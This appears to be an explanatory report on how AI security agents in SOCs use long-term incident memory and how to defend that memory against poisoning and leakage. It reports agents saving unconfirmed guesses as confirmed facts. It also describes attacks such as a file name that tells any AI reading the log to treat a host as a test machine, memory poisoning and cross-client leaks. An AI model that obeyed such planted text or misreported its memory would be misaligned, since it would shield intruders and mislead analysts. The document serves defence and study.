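# Long-term incident memory for AI security agents, and how to guard it against poisoning and leaks

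## Security agents, incident records and long-term memory

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation for attacks and respond to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, notices from monitoring software that something on the network should be checked. SOCs have begun to hand part of this work to security agents, which are large language models with tools for searching logs, looking up suspicious addresses and, where the organisation allows it, carrying out response steps.

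A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so an agent that worked on a case on Monday has no knowledge of it on Thursday unless a store outside the model holds a record. An incident memory is an external store of knowledge from past alerts and incidents that agents can use in later sessions. Each entry has content (what happened, what the analyst concluded) and metadata (who wrote it, when, on what evidence). SOCs already rely on this kind of knowledge, which is held in ticket archives, written procedures and the memories of senior analysts. Giving it to agents could reduce repeated work, but it also gives attackers a new target. Anyone who can add a false entry can influence decisions long afterwards, and anyone who can read the store can learn where the defences are weak.

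### One alert, from detection to lessons learned

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on incident response, SP 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computing asset, even a user logging in. It reserves "incident" for an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks law or security policy. Much of a SOC's effort goes into finding the few incidents among the events.

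An invented case shows the stages. At 02:10 on a Tuesday, a detection rule fires at a mid-sized company because PowerShell has run on FILE-07, a file server, under the account svc-backup. PowerShell is a scripting tool that comes with Windows. Administrators use it to automate routine jobs, and intruders like it because it is already on the machine. The account is a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person. Nelson and colleagues recommend sending alerts to SOC staff and tools, and suggest opening tickets automatically for certain types of alert. The company follows this advice, so a case file exists by 02:11.

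Agents usually start work when an alert arrives. In ALERT-BENCH, the test environment built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each system receives one alert from a detector and searches a live log platform for evidence. Its task is triage, a first look after which it either closes the alert or escalates it. Human SOCs also separate triage from further investigation. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, triage alerts, tier 2 investigates those they escalate, and tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for threats that have not triggered an alert.

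In triage, closing a real incident is much worse than escalating a harmless one. A needless escalation wastes a colleague's time, but after a mistaken closure nobody has a reason to reopen the ticket, so the attack may continue.

That mistake is easy to make when there are so many alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), a design for a team of triage agents, reports that SOCs often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research that found false-positive rates near 99% and industry reports of 40–45%. Those figures are too far apart to plan with, so a SOC would do better to measure its own rate. At either rate, though, a large part of tier 1 work is recognising harmless activity, often the same activity that triggered alerts the week before.

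Investigating an alert means gathering enough context to decide. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, 2026) breaks this work into steps that a model can follow. Predefined queries first give an overview of the available logs. The model then chooses further queries based on that overview, extracts the raw evidence from the results and gives a verdict. The same model's verdicts were significantly less accurate without this workflow. *CORTEX* divides similar steps among several agents. One picks the workflow, others query logs and threat intelligence, and one weighs the evidence. For the alert on FILE-07, an agent would check which program launched PowerShell, which machine svc-backup logged in from, and whether a backup job was due at that hour.

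If the evidence points to an intruder, the response begins with containment, to stop the incident from spreading. Eradication then removes malware and closes the ways in, and recovery follows. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, while still letting incident handlers choose actions themselves. Isolating FILE-07 would cut off an intruder, but also everyone who needs the files.

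SOCs differ in how much of this they let an agent decide alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university SOC, where two doctoral researchers worked as analysts and deployed an agent that reads the ticket, queries the logs, checks indicators against internal and external services and drafts a report. A human must still close the ticket and answer for the decision, even if the agent supplied wrong information. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) aims for more autonomy by trying to let the agent close a wider range of false positives without a person, provided that it misses no high-risk alert in the cases used to improve it. Meeting that condition does not guarantee that the agent will catch attacks outside those cases.

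Older NIST guidance placed lessons learned at the end of the incident response cycle, which suited a time when recovery took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to share many lessons as soon as they identify them. They still recommend a "lessons learned" meeting, especially after a major incident, to review what happened, what people did about it and how well it worked. They also advise teams to consider known false positives when deciding whether to declare an incident. Both pieces of advice are of little use unless someone keeps the knowledge where the next shift can find it.

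In the invented case, the analyst on duty calls the storage team, learns that the nightly backup runs as a PowerShell script under the account svc-backup, and closes the ticket. The agent that helped her then records in a memory entry that night-time PowerShell activity by svc-backup on the server FILE-07 is the backup job and harmless. An exception is an entry like this one, which marks activity as harmless so that nobody needs to escalate it.

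### What a new session lacks

Without that entry, the next night's agent has extensive information about PowerShell but no record of the phone call. It can repeat the whole investigation, escalate again, or guess.

The right verdict on many alerts depends on local knowledge of this sort. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, point out that mainstream security tools often fail to connect alerts to knowledge of which assets matter to the business, what sort of people use the network and which rules the organisation must obey. Much of this is tacit knowledge that analysts have never written down and may find hard to put into words. Albanese and colleagues propose treating the agent as an apprentice. A human apprentice learns by working beside an analyst and being corrected, but an agent loses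 those corrections at the end of the session unless a separate process captures them. The knowledge also changes. Chen and colleagues list asset priorities, business context, past decisions on similar alerts and analysts' appetite for risk among the things that change too fast for a fixed prompt or rule set.

Engineers have several ways of putting past information in front of a model, and they differ in who controls what goes in.

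The **context window** is the text that the model can take in at once, including its instructions, the alert and the query results so far. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats it as the agent's short-term memory. When the window overflows, the surrounding software must cut or summarise the text, which can remove the instructions meant to keep the agent safe. A bigger window helps within one investigation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is still not a long-term memory, because nothing automatically keeps its contents, shares them or brings them back in a later session.

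**Retrieval from fixed documents**, the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation, adds a search before the model answers. Software looks through a collection, such as the SOC's runbooks (written procedures for common alerts) or server list, and copies the relevant passages into the context window. A corrupted document still corrupts the answer, but the agent only reads the collection, and the people who maintain it make any changes.

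**Writable memory** uses the same search step, but the agent can add to the store it searches. This is the important change for security, because text the agent read in a log can become part of the organisation's own knowledge within days, without anyone deciding that it should.

### Cases, facts and procedures

Wibowo and Polyzos divide long-term memory into episodic, semantic and procedural, terms from the psychology of human memory. Episodic memory holds particular cases. An entry might record that one Tuesday an alert fired for svc-backup on FILE-07, the analyst called the storage team, and she closed the ticket at 02:40. Semantic memory holds facts not tied to any one case, such as the fact that svc-backup runs the backup of FILE-07 between 02:00 and 03:00. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as comparing the program that launched PowerShell with the list of scheduled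 jobs before closing an alert on a file server. *REFINE* implements procedural memory by storing analysts' triage expertise as a skill, a reusable package that specifies rules of judgement, how to reason along a chain of evidence and how to call the tools. It revises the skill when analysts' decisions differ from it.

Some real entries fit more than one category. The svc-backup exception, for example, is worded as a fact, rests on a single case and works as a rule for future alerts. The case record shows that one analyst made one phone call about one night, but the exception covers every night and no longer mentions the call. Lin and colleagues warn that a summariser authorised to edit the memory can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact in this way.

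To use these entries, the system first has to find the right one. This step is called retrieval, and it is often done by embedding search. A separate model converts each entry into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the new alert in the same way and fetches the entries whose lists are closest to it, so it can match "PowerShell at 2 a.m." with "overnight script activity" although the words differ. But alerts with similar meanings can have different causes. If an intruder steals the svc-backup password and runs PowerShell on FILE-07 at 02:10, the alert will be almost identical to the harmless one, and the search will return the exception.

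### The six phases of an entry's life

Lin and colleagues organise the research on memory security around six phases. The right-hand column below shows what could happen to the invented exception in each phase if some things go wrong.

| Phase | What happens | The svc-backup exception |
|---|---|---|
| Write | An agent or a person commits content to the memory. | The agent saves the exception after the analyst closes the ticket. |
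| Store | The system indexes, compresses, merges and discards entries. | A summariser merges it with two similar notes into a broader one: service accounts run PowerShell at night. |
| Retrieve | A search brings entries back into the context window. | A new alert on another server calls up the broader note. |
| Execute | The entries shape the agent's reasoning, plans and tool use. | The agent skips the check of scheduled jobs and closes the alert. |
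| Share and propagate | Content spreads to other agents, users or sessions. | Agents at a subsidiary start to use the note. |
| Forget and rollback | Operators delete entries or restore the memory to an earlier state (rollback). | The backup moves to a new account and an analyst deletes the original exception. The broader note survives. |

Each step in that column looks reasonable on its own. The phone call was real, the summary was a fair guess and the deletion was correct. The harm appears in a different phase from the one where it entered, which is why it helps to think in phases. Lin and colleagues make the same point about deliberate attacks, where the planting is over before the use begins, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot observe both. To connect them, an investigator needs provenance, the record of where an entry came from and which entries or evidence it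 derives from.

### Poisoning, leakage and text that attackers write

Poisoning means getting false or misleading content, or instructions, into the memory so that they affect later decisions. Leakage means revealing stored content, or the fact that it is stored, to someone not entitled to know.

If the svc-backup exception is false, or true but too broad, an intruder who takes over the account can run scripts on FILE-07 at night, and the agent will file the activity under backups. If the exception leaks, an intruder learns which account, server and hour nobody is watching, and a correct exception helps them more than a wrong one. Ordinary incident records carry similar risks. Nelson and colleagues note that these records can include exploited vulnerabilities, recent breaches and the names of users who may have misbehaved, and recommend restricting access to authorised staff.

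Prompt injection can lead to either result. It occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. A language model receives both instructions and evidence as text in its context window, and it does not reliably keep them apart. An attacker might create a file whose name contains an instruction for any AI system reading the log to treat the host as a test machine. If the agent follows the instruction only during that investigation, the damage may end with the session. If it also saves "this host is a test machine" as a memory entry, the injection has become poisoning, and later agents will read the claim as a remembered fact, without the suspicious instruction that produced it. Poisoning can also happen without injection, because a plain false statement in a plausible place may be enough.

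Security agents routinely read hostile text that many other business agents encounter only occasionally: phishing emails, malware command lines, file names, and the fields of web requests that end up in server logs. Attackers chose much of the wording, but the agent has to read it because it is evidence. Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCyOps*, single out security operations as a hard case for this reason, and add that adversaries have a direct incentive to corrupt the threat knowledge that such agents accumulate. The consequences are also worse than the errors a corrupted agent would make in another department, because one in the SOC shields the intruder it was supposed to help find.

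Memory makes the attacker's job even easier. Mitra and colleagues write that, unlike a corrupted tool call, which fails once, a corrupted memory entry can keep spreading errors across sessions and agents even if the attacker no longer has access. They also cite a reported average of 181 days for a SOC to identify a breach. A false exception written to memory in the first week of an intrusion could therefore distort triage for months before anyone has reason to doubt it.

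## What remembered incidents add, and the errors they carry forward

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much looking up earlier cases improves an agent's work. Few researchers have measured this for security work, and most of the security agents they have built do not record new cases. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents from January 2023 to March 2026. It counts long-term memory in 57% of them, but that includes reference collections that people assembled in advance. Only 7% of the papers describe an agent that writes its own results to memory. The sample also covers penetration testing, code repair and other security work, so the share among SOC agents may differ.

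### Gains in simulation and in triage

Liu and Anwar (2025), in *AutoBnB-RAG*, compared agents that could consult incident reports with agents that could not. The agents played Backdoors & Breaches, a card game that simulates incident response. One agent draws four hidden cards, each representing a stage of an attack, and five others have ten turns to uncover them. On each turn, the five choose an investigative procedure, such as reviewing firewall logs, and roll a 20-sided die. A roll of 11 or more uncovers a card if the procedure can detect that kind of attack. In the versions with retrieval, a failed turn triggers a search of a document collection, and the team reads the results.

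Eight differently organised teams, all running on GPT-4o, played 30 games in each version. On average, they won 27% of games without documents, 44% with 125 technical web pages, and 54% with 100 invented incident reports. The incident reports helped, but general reference material with no case histories accounts for about 17 of the 27 percentage points gained.

The game also overstates the value of memory. The invented reports describe attacks built from the same deck of cards the game uses, though in different combinations, so agents can learn more about the game from them than they could learn about a network from a real ticket archive. Every game contains an attack, so the agents never have to decide whether an alert is harmless, which is most of triage.

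*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes RCACopilot, an earlier system for diagnosing cloud outages. On-call engineers write "handlers", fixed routines that collect the right diagnostic data for an incident. A language model then predicts the category of root cause and explains it. Diagnosing security incidents is a similar problem, except that an attacker can deliberately make an attack look like a recent harmless incident.

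Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to the decision a SOC cares about. They took alerts and analysts' verdicts from a large company's SOC, let three methods learn from 100 earlier alerts in each of four scenarios, and tested the results on 150 later ones. Each method turns past verdicts into written guidance rather than looking up individual cases. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt, ACE accumulates a list of rules, and REFINE revises a skill without allowing any missed threat among the earlier alerts. For comparison, they also ran the same model without learned guidance.

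Each table cell shows the share of all verdicts that were correct, followed by the share of threats that the agent wrongly closed.

| Scenario (threats among the 150 later alerts) | No learned guidance | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (66) | 49% / 2% | 73% / 15% | 72% / 16% | 63% / 0% |
| Suspicious processes on a host (60) | 72% / 23% | 73% / 51% | 75% / 42% | 78% / 19% |
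| Theft of password hashes (19) | 55% / 17% | 87% / 51% | 82% / 8% | 54% / 0% |
| Command-and-control traffic (5) | 89% / 0% | 99% / 7% | 99% / 0% | 98% / 0% |

GEPA raised accuracy in all four scenarios but also missed more threats in all four. Both can happen because most of the alerts are harmless, so an agent that closes alerts more readily gets more verdicts right overall. REFINE never missed more threats than the agent without guidance and was more accurate in three scenarios. Past verdicts can therefore improve triage, but a method that optimizes only for accuracy when learning from them may learn to overlook attacks.

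Two things weaken this evidence. The reference verdicts are the analysts' own daily decisions, so if an analyst wrongly closed an intrusion, an agent that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The last scenario also has only five threats, too few to support any conclusion about missed threats.

### A vendor's test of "institutional memory"

Stellar Cyber, which sells a SOC platform, published a test of a feature much closer to the svc-backup exception. When an analyst overrides a verdict and gives a reason, the platform stores the reason and takes it into account when a matching alert arrives. The test used 150 alerts from a production environment. Several AI reviewers judged each alert blind, and a human expert's labels anchored their judgements. The company then selected the alerts its system had originally got wrong, stored a correction for each, and reran triage on those alerts.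 About 13% of the verdicts matched the reference with the memory off, and about 52% with it on.

Stellar Cyber reran only alerts that its system had got wrong, with the corrections for those alerts already in memory. The result shows that a stored correction can change the verdict on the alert it came from, though nearly half the verdicts stayed wrong. It doesn't measure how much the correction would help with future alerts. Because the test left out alerts that the system had judged correctly, its starting figure was low and it couldn't detect cases where memory makes a correct verdict wrong. Stellar Cyber warns that the numbers come from an internal test on corrected alerts and don't guarantee results in production.

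For an independent test, someone with no stake in the product would need to choose the alerts, including some that arrived after the corrections and some that the system already handled well. The testers should also publish how many alerts were used to calculate each percentage and how many of the errors were missed attacks.

### Errors that need no attacker

Memory can make an agent worse even if nobody tampers with it. When an agent finds a record that closely matches its current task, it tends to repeat what the record shows. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "experience-following". The paper studies one agent that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that classifies network traffic by type of attack.

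Each agent started with a small stock of examples. Compared with saving nothing new, saving every finished task lowered accuracy on health records from 16.9% to 13.0% and success at driving from 40.5% to 32.5%. The network agent's score hardly changed, going from 60.3% to 60.0%. Saving only results that matched the known right answer raised the three scores to 38.9%, 50.9% and 63.3%. The network task, which is the closest to security, gained the least. A SOC usually cannot check results this way, because a mistaken closure looks the same in the archive as a correct one.

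Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the errors accumulate. In the driving task, they replaced the stored results with correct ones and changed nothing else. The agent that saved everything fell further and further behind this error-free version. So did an agent that saved whatever another language model had approved.

Suppose an agent in a SOC wrongly closes an alert about svc-backup and saves the case. The next night it retrieves that case, closes a new alert because of it, and saves that too. If this happens every night, after a month the memory holds thirty matching closures. They will look like strong evidence to an analyst who looks them up, even though they all derive from the first mistake.

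Deleting the first record would not necessarily help. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call "error reproduction", in which an agent infers a faulty rule from records of its past work, follows it, and then infers the same rule again from the new records. Their direct evidence for the loop is only a statistical association between earlier and later rules, but their comparison of memory designs offers some indirect support. They tested three models on simulated household chores, web shopping and science experiments. Agents given raw records of past attempts outperformed a basic agent without stored experience in all nine combinations of model and task. Adding stored rules to those records lowered success in seven of the nine. The worst case was Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, where success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the basic agent's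 9.4%.

Correct entries can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues give the example of an address that analysts treated as a threat until the firewall blocked it. New alerts about it are then safe to dismiss, and an agent that remembers the old verdict wastes time on them. The opposite change is more dangerous. After the backup moves to a new account, any activity under svc-backup is suspicious, but the remembered exception still marks it as harmless. Saving the new fact beside the old one may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, includes cases where an outdated entry still affected the answer even though the agent had recognised the newer one.

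Rules can also fail on new alerts because of overfitting, which means they match the details of old alerts too closely to work on others. In the host-process scenario, ACE's rules caught 99% of threats among the alerts it had learned from but only 58% among later ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting.

Errors can also arise when the agent writes its notes. Lin and colleagues warned that summaries can turn tentative claims into apparent facts, and two studies of personal assistants have since measured something similar. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on each of 32 combinations of model and assistant software. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim in one chat. In a later chat, the assistant answers questions that the claim might affect, with access to its notes but not to the first chat.

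In 38.8% of runs, the assistant saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a settled preference, a fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0%, the note no longer showed where the claim came from. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Differences between the claims that assistants save and those they don't could explain part of that gap, but within the same task, runs where the assistant saved the claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often.

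The wording of a claim strongly affected whether it was kept. OpenClaw, one of the two assistants, saved 77% of claims when they were phrased as procedures and 7% of the same claims when they were phrased as opinions. If security agents behave this way, an analyst who types "treat night-time PowerShell on FILE-07 as the backup" is much more likely to leave a lasting note than one who types "probably the backup", even if both know equally little.

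Agents can also record their own guesses as confirmed facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined proposals that two assistants had made and kept in memory, although the user had never accepted them. Between 86% and 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In a SOC, an agent might suggest in its draft report that the activity is the backup job. The analyst closes the ticket without commenting on the suggestion, and the memory entry records that an analyst confirmed it. The rates for security agents may be quite different, but a SOC can check its own by comparing a sample of entries with the tickets behind them.

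### Comparing the same agent with memory on and off

With so little outside evidence, a SOC has to test for itself whether a memory helps, which it can do by replaying old alerts. *ALERT-BENCH* is a useful example, although it does not test memory. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* used it to replay recorded logs, giving every system the same 1,247 alerts, model and tools, and hiding the correct verdicts until scoring. A SOC can run the same agent twice in this way, once with the memory on and once with it off.

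The team should split the cases by date. For example, it might build the memory only from cases closed before 1 June and test on later alerts. If an incident spans that date, all of its alerts should go on the same side of the split. A summary written in July should be left out of the memory even if it describes a case from May, because its author already knew what happened next.

Splitting the data by date still leaves some easy answers. In the *ALERT-BENCH* sample, all 187 alerts from one rule about web server errors belong to the attack, and all 433 alerts about successful mail logins are harmless. An agent that remembers a few earlier alerts from each rule could give the right verdicts without investigating. Alerts do repeat in real SOC work, and an agent should benefit from that, but the team needs to report results for familiar and unfamiliar alerts separately because a good score on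 familiar alerts can hide a poor score on unfamiliar ones.

Both runs need the same model, instructions, tools and search limits. If the agent can find the backup schedule only through its memory, the test may show only that it needs access to the schedule. Liu and Anwar's result with web pages is a reason to let the agent read the ordinary runbooks in both runs. Verdicts also vary between attempts, so each alert needs several.

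The original ticket may contain the same mistake that the memory copied, so it is not a reliable reference for judging the verdicts. An analyst who has seen neither verdict should review every alert on which the two runs disagree, plus a random sample of those that both closed. The team should also run the test once with the memory frozen and once with the agent adding entries as it works through the alerts in date order. Only the second pass can show whether the agent stores its own mistakes and then repeats them on later alerts.

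Missed attacks need to be counted separately from false positives. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model that reviewed alerts closed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that included evidence of an attack. Because one attack can produce several alerts, the more important figure may be the number of detected attacks with no alert left in the analysts' queue, which was 12 to 17 of 39.

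A single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 test alerts come from attacks. With the memory off, the agent closes 4 of the 40 and escalates 300 harmless alerts. With it on, the agent closes 7 attack alerts and escalates 120 harmless ones. Accuracy rises from 69.6% to 87.3%, and analysts save 45 hours at 15 minutes per escalation, but the agent misses three more attacks. Where to set the limit is a question for acceptance testing, but the team can discuss it only if the report lists hours saved and missed attacks separately.

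Most SOCs will have too few confirmed attacks to measure an agent's miss rate precisely. Even if an agent catches all 60 out of 60 attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Staged attacks can add to the number, and at least one should use the svc-backup account to run PowerShell on FILE-07 at 02:10.

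## Choosing what to store, in what form and in whose keeping

A SOC needs a memory before it can run that comparison, and the memory's form largely determines how useful and how dangerous it will be. The SOC could keep the lesson from the FILE-07 alert in an old ticket, a database record, a paragraph in a summary, a rule in the detection software or a small change to the model itself. It could also keep nothing.

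### Six options, from keeping nothing to retraining the model

The simplest design discards the agent's notes when the case closes. The agent can still query other systems, such as the company's job scheduler. If it has that access, it can check at 02:11 whether a backup is due and get a more current answer than any stored note. It loses only what is recorded nowhere else, such as the storage team's explanation on the phone. For every proposed entry, the SOC should therefore check whether another system already holds the fact and keeps it up to date.

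A searchable archive of closed cases keeps tickets as people and agents wrote them. Raw records did well in the comparison by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, and they let a later reader see what the analyst checked. But tickets contain whatever the attacker wrote in the logs, and any password or name that somebody pasted in. Deleting a ticket may leave copies behind. *MemLeak* (2026), a benchmark for agents that store text and images, traces how one fact spreads into a text entry, its embedding, links in a graph and other facts derived from it. When a user asks for deletion, systems usually remove only the text entry.

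Structured facts go into records with fixed fields, such as account, host and hours. Ordinary software can compare these fields with a new alert and reject a record with a blank field, without using a language model. Strict formats also limit what an attacker can insert. A SHA-256 hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, always has 64 hexadecimal characters, so nobody can fit an instruction into it. But someone has to design the fields in advance, and knowledge that doesn't fit them gets lost.

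Some systems store structured facts in a knowledge graph, a network of accounts, machines and weaknesses and the relationships between them. Nie and colleagues found knowledge graphs in 10% of the papers they reviewed. A graph can show, for example, which other servers svc-backup can reach, but attackers can target the software that merges new facts into it. Lin and colleagues describe one such attack, ShadowMerge, which uses ordinary conversations to introduce conflicting relationships. The merging step places these relationships close to the genuine ones, so a search is more likely to return both.

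Model-written summaries condense many cases into a few paragraphs. They are useful for questions such as what kinds of phishing the company saw last quarter, but they are a poor basis for closing an alert because the model may drop a condition or overstate how certain a finding was. Lin and colleagues cite experiments with the MemForm benchmark in which changing the order in which experiences were consolidated could alter an agent's later behaviour, even though each experience was valid. Removing one case from a summary is also awkward, and deleting the whole summary loses information about every other case it covers.

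Procedures are text that the agent follows, while detection rules are code that runs in the monitoring software before any agent starts. Engineers can test a rule on old logs, review each change and undo it. In one system that Nie and colleagues reviewed, a language model writes intrusion-detection rules from vulnerability reports, attack samples and existing rules, but other components assess and deploy them. Rules that suppress alerts need particular care. If the svc-backup exception becomes such a rule, the alert never fires, so no agent or analyst can question the exception.

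The harm from a bad procedure is hard to undo once agents have built on it. Lin and colleagues report a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly derived new skills from its earlier work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. An idealised clean-up that also removed every skill derived from them recovered more, but still not all of it. A SOC therefore needs to record which cases each procedure came from. One system in the survey, Zep Agent Skills, links the fields of a skill to the agent runs that support them. Deleting one of those runs withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired.

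Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples, here past incidents, so that the lessons are stored in its weights. The agent then doesn't need to search for them, and they take up no space in the context window. This can work for stable skills, such as writing queries in the language of the company's log platform. Nie and colleagues list seven papers with fine-tuned components, including Cyber-Zero, which generated its training material from public write-ups of hacking competitions.

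Confidential incidents are much less suitable for fine-tuning. Nobody can open the weights to find the entry about svc-backup, correct it when the backup moves, or confirm that it is gone. Mitra and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training data from language models with targeted queries. Anyone allowed to use the fine-tuned model might be able to recover part of a case.

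The ratings below are judgements based on how each form works, since the available studies tested different agents on different tasks.

| Form | Usefulness for later alerts | Exposure to poisoning | Exposure to leakage | Inspection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory beyond the case | Low, unless other systems hold the local facts | Low: a false claim ends with the case | Low | Nothing to inspect or remove |
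| Archive of closed cases | High, including for unusual cases | High: tickets quote text that attackers wrote | High: tickets may contain passwords, names and weaknesses | Easy to read, but copies may survive in the search index |
| Structured facts | High for routine questions, low for anything without a field | Medium: little room for instructions, but a false value still does harm | Medium: short, but precise about accounts and hours | Easy: software can find, correct and expire each record |
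| Model-written summaries | Medium: good for overviews | High: the model may turn a planted claim into a general statement | Medium: fewer details, but from more cases | Easy to read, hard to remove one case's contribution |
| Procedures and detection rules | High for recurring work | Medium to high: few entries, each affecting many alerts | Medium: they show what the SOC does and doesn't check | Easy with version control, harder once other procedures derive from them |
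| Fine-tuning on past cases | High for stable skills, low for changing facts | High: no visible entry for a reviewer to question | High: users may extract parts of cases | Very hard: removal usually means retraining |

Most SOCs will want a mixture of storage forms. Anything that can help close an alert should be a structured record, with the ticket archive kept as the evidence behind it. Procedures belong under version control with the rest of the detection code. Summaries can help people find relevant cases if each summary links to the cases it covers. Confidential cases should stay out of fine-tuning until someone can show how to remove a case from the trained model.

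### The svc-backup note as a record

The agent's original one-sentence note covers every script on every night, with no end date. A structured version would be much narrower.

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Account | svc-backup | Activity by another service account passes as the backup. |
| Host | FILE-07 | The exception spreads to other servers that the account can reach. |
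| Script hash | SHA-256 of the approved backup script | An intruder runs a different script under the same account. |
| Hours | 02:00–03:00, server time | The exception covers activity at noon, or at any time of night. |
| Owner | Storage team, on-call engineer | Nobody knows whom to ask when the job changes. |
| Evidence link | The Tuesday ticket and the storage team's job definition | A guess passes as a confirmed fact, or thirty copies of one closure pass as thirty confirmations. |
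| Sensitivity | Restricted to triage agents and SOC analysts | The account and its backup hours appear in a report for a wider audience. |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the storage team last confirmed the job | The exception outlives the job. |

The script hash is the most important field for catching an intruder with a stolen password, because the intruder's script could match the account, host and hours but not the hash. The analyst should compute the hash from the storage team's approved copy of the script. If she takes it from an alert that an intruder caused, she will record the intruder's script as the backup.

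The phone call did not provide a hash, so the agent cannot complete the record that night. It can save a draft, which software can keep out of use until someone fills in the blank field. The free-text note also lacked a hash, but nothing in it showed that anyone had skipped a check.

When the storage team updates the script, its hash will change and the exception will stop matching, so an analyst will have to look at a harmless alert.

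Some attacks would still match every field. If the script reads its destination from a settings file or the command line, an intruder can change the destination and send the company's data elsewhere without changing the script's hash. For such scripts, the record needs another field for the approved destination.

The new version also leaves out the word "harmless". It describes the activity the storage team expects, and separate rules for live decisions determine what an agent may do when an alert matches. The system should add some details automatically, including who wrote the entry. MemCube, a format that Lin and colleagues describe, attaches each entry's source, version, sensitivity and time when the system saves it.

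### Who should hold the store

One store shared by all agents is the simplest arrangement. The triage agent can immediately use what the investigating agent learned, and an analyst has to correct an entry only once. But agents can reveal stored information to people who should not see it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's crystallography methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks about the group's activities, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the direction of unpublished work. In a SOC, an analyst outside an inquiry might ask about recent cases on FILE-07 and learn from the agent that an employee is suspected of stealing data.

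Giving each agent or SOC phase its own store limits what a corrupted agent can read or damage, but it also keeps useful knowledge from the others. If the investigating agent saves the svc-backup record only in its own store, the triage agent will keep escalating the same alert. Copying the record to the triage agent's store fixes this, but any later correction must reach both copies. Lin and colleagues add that moving a private entry into shared memory can give a second agent access to evidence collected for a different task.

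A managed security provider, which monitors networks for many client organisations, has more reason to keep its clients' stores separate. Many companies could have an account called svc-backup. In a pooled store, a search prompted by one client's alert might return another client's exception. That would disclose the second client's backup arrangements and could lead the agent to wrongly close the first client's alert.

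*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, describes two ways to prevent leaks between clients. A provider can keep a separate search index for each client, or label every entry with its client and filter the results. Lin and colleagues report that, in experiments with invented users, either method could block leaks from pooled retrieval, as could checking who owned the results before the model read them. Separate stores with separate credentials are still safer against programming errors, because one forgotten filter in a pooled store can expose every client.

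The model's context window should not hold more than one client's material at a time either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers train most language models to talk with one user at a time, so a model that handles several parties' information in one window cannot reliably track whose it is. It cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found roughly 40% privacy leakage when models summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. A provider should therefore use a fresh session for each client. The server that runs the model can also leak information, because some servers save time by reusing calculations for requests that begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* cites research in which this reuse exposed one user's prompts to another.

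Strict separation prevents the provider from using an attack on one client to warn the others. The provider could keep a second, shared store of malicious addresses and file hashes, with all client details removed. Exceptions should never go into that store, since activity that is routine at one company may be an attack at another.

A SOC can also put its memory behind a separate service, so that every request passes through the same checks and agents never access the database themselves. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues built and tested one such service, MemClaw, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Each entry is scoped to one agent, a team, a whole client organisation or a group restricted by policy. When an agent searches, the service first finds entries similar in meaning to the query, then removes those the agent may not see and resolves conflicts between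 old and new versions.

In tests, the service correctly traced all 50 chains of derived entries back to their writers, but two faults emerged. First, an agent could read an entry belonging to another agent or team in the same client organisation by requesting it by ID, though entries remained separate between organisations. The operators fixed this during the study. Second, a filter for near-duplicates could reject a new entry that contradicted an old one before the contradiction detector examined it. For example, a note that svc-backup no longer runs the backup on FILE-07 might be similar enough to the old exception to be rejected, leaving the exception in force.

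Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, and they tested their own service without comparing it with others. The good results may not carry over to other products. The faults are more useful to a buyer because they show what to look for. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, describes a similar problem in its own review interface. Someone allowed to manage one agent's memories could approve or delete another agent's entry by guessing its ID. The interface now checks the agent as well as the entry, but its operators still share one access token, so it cannot give them different permissions.

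### AgenticCyOps: access by phase and a memory agent

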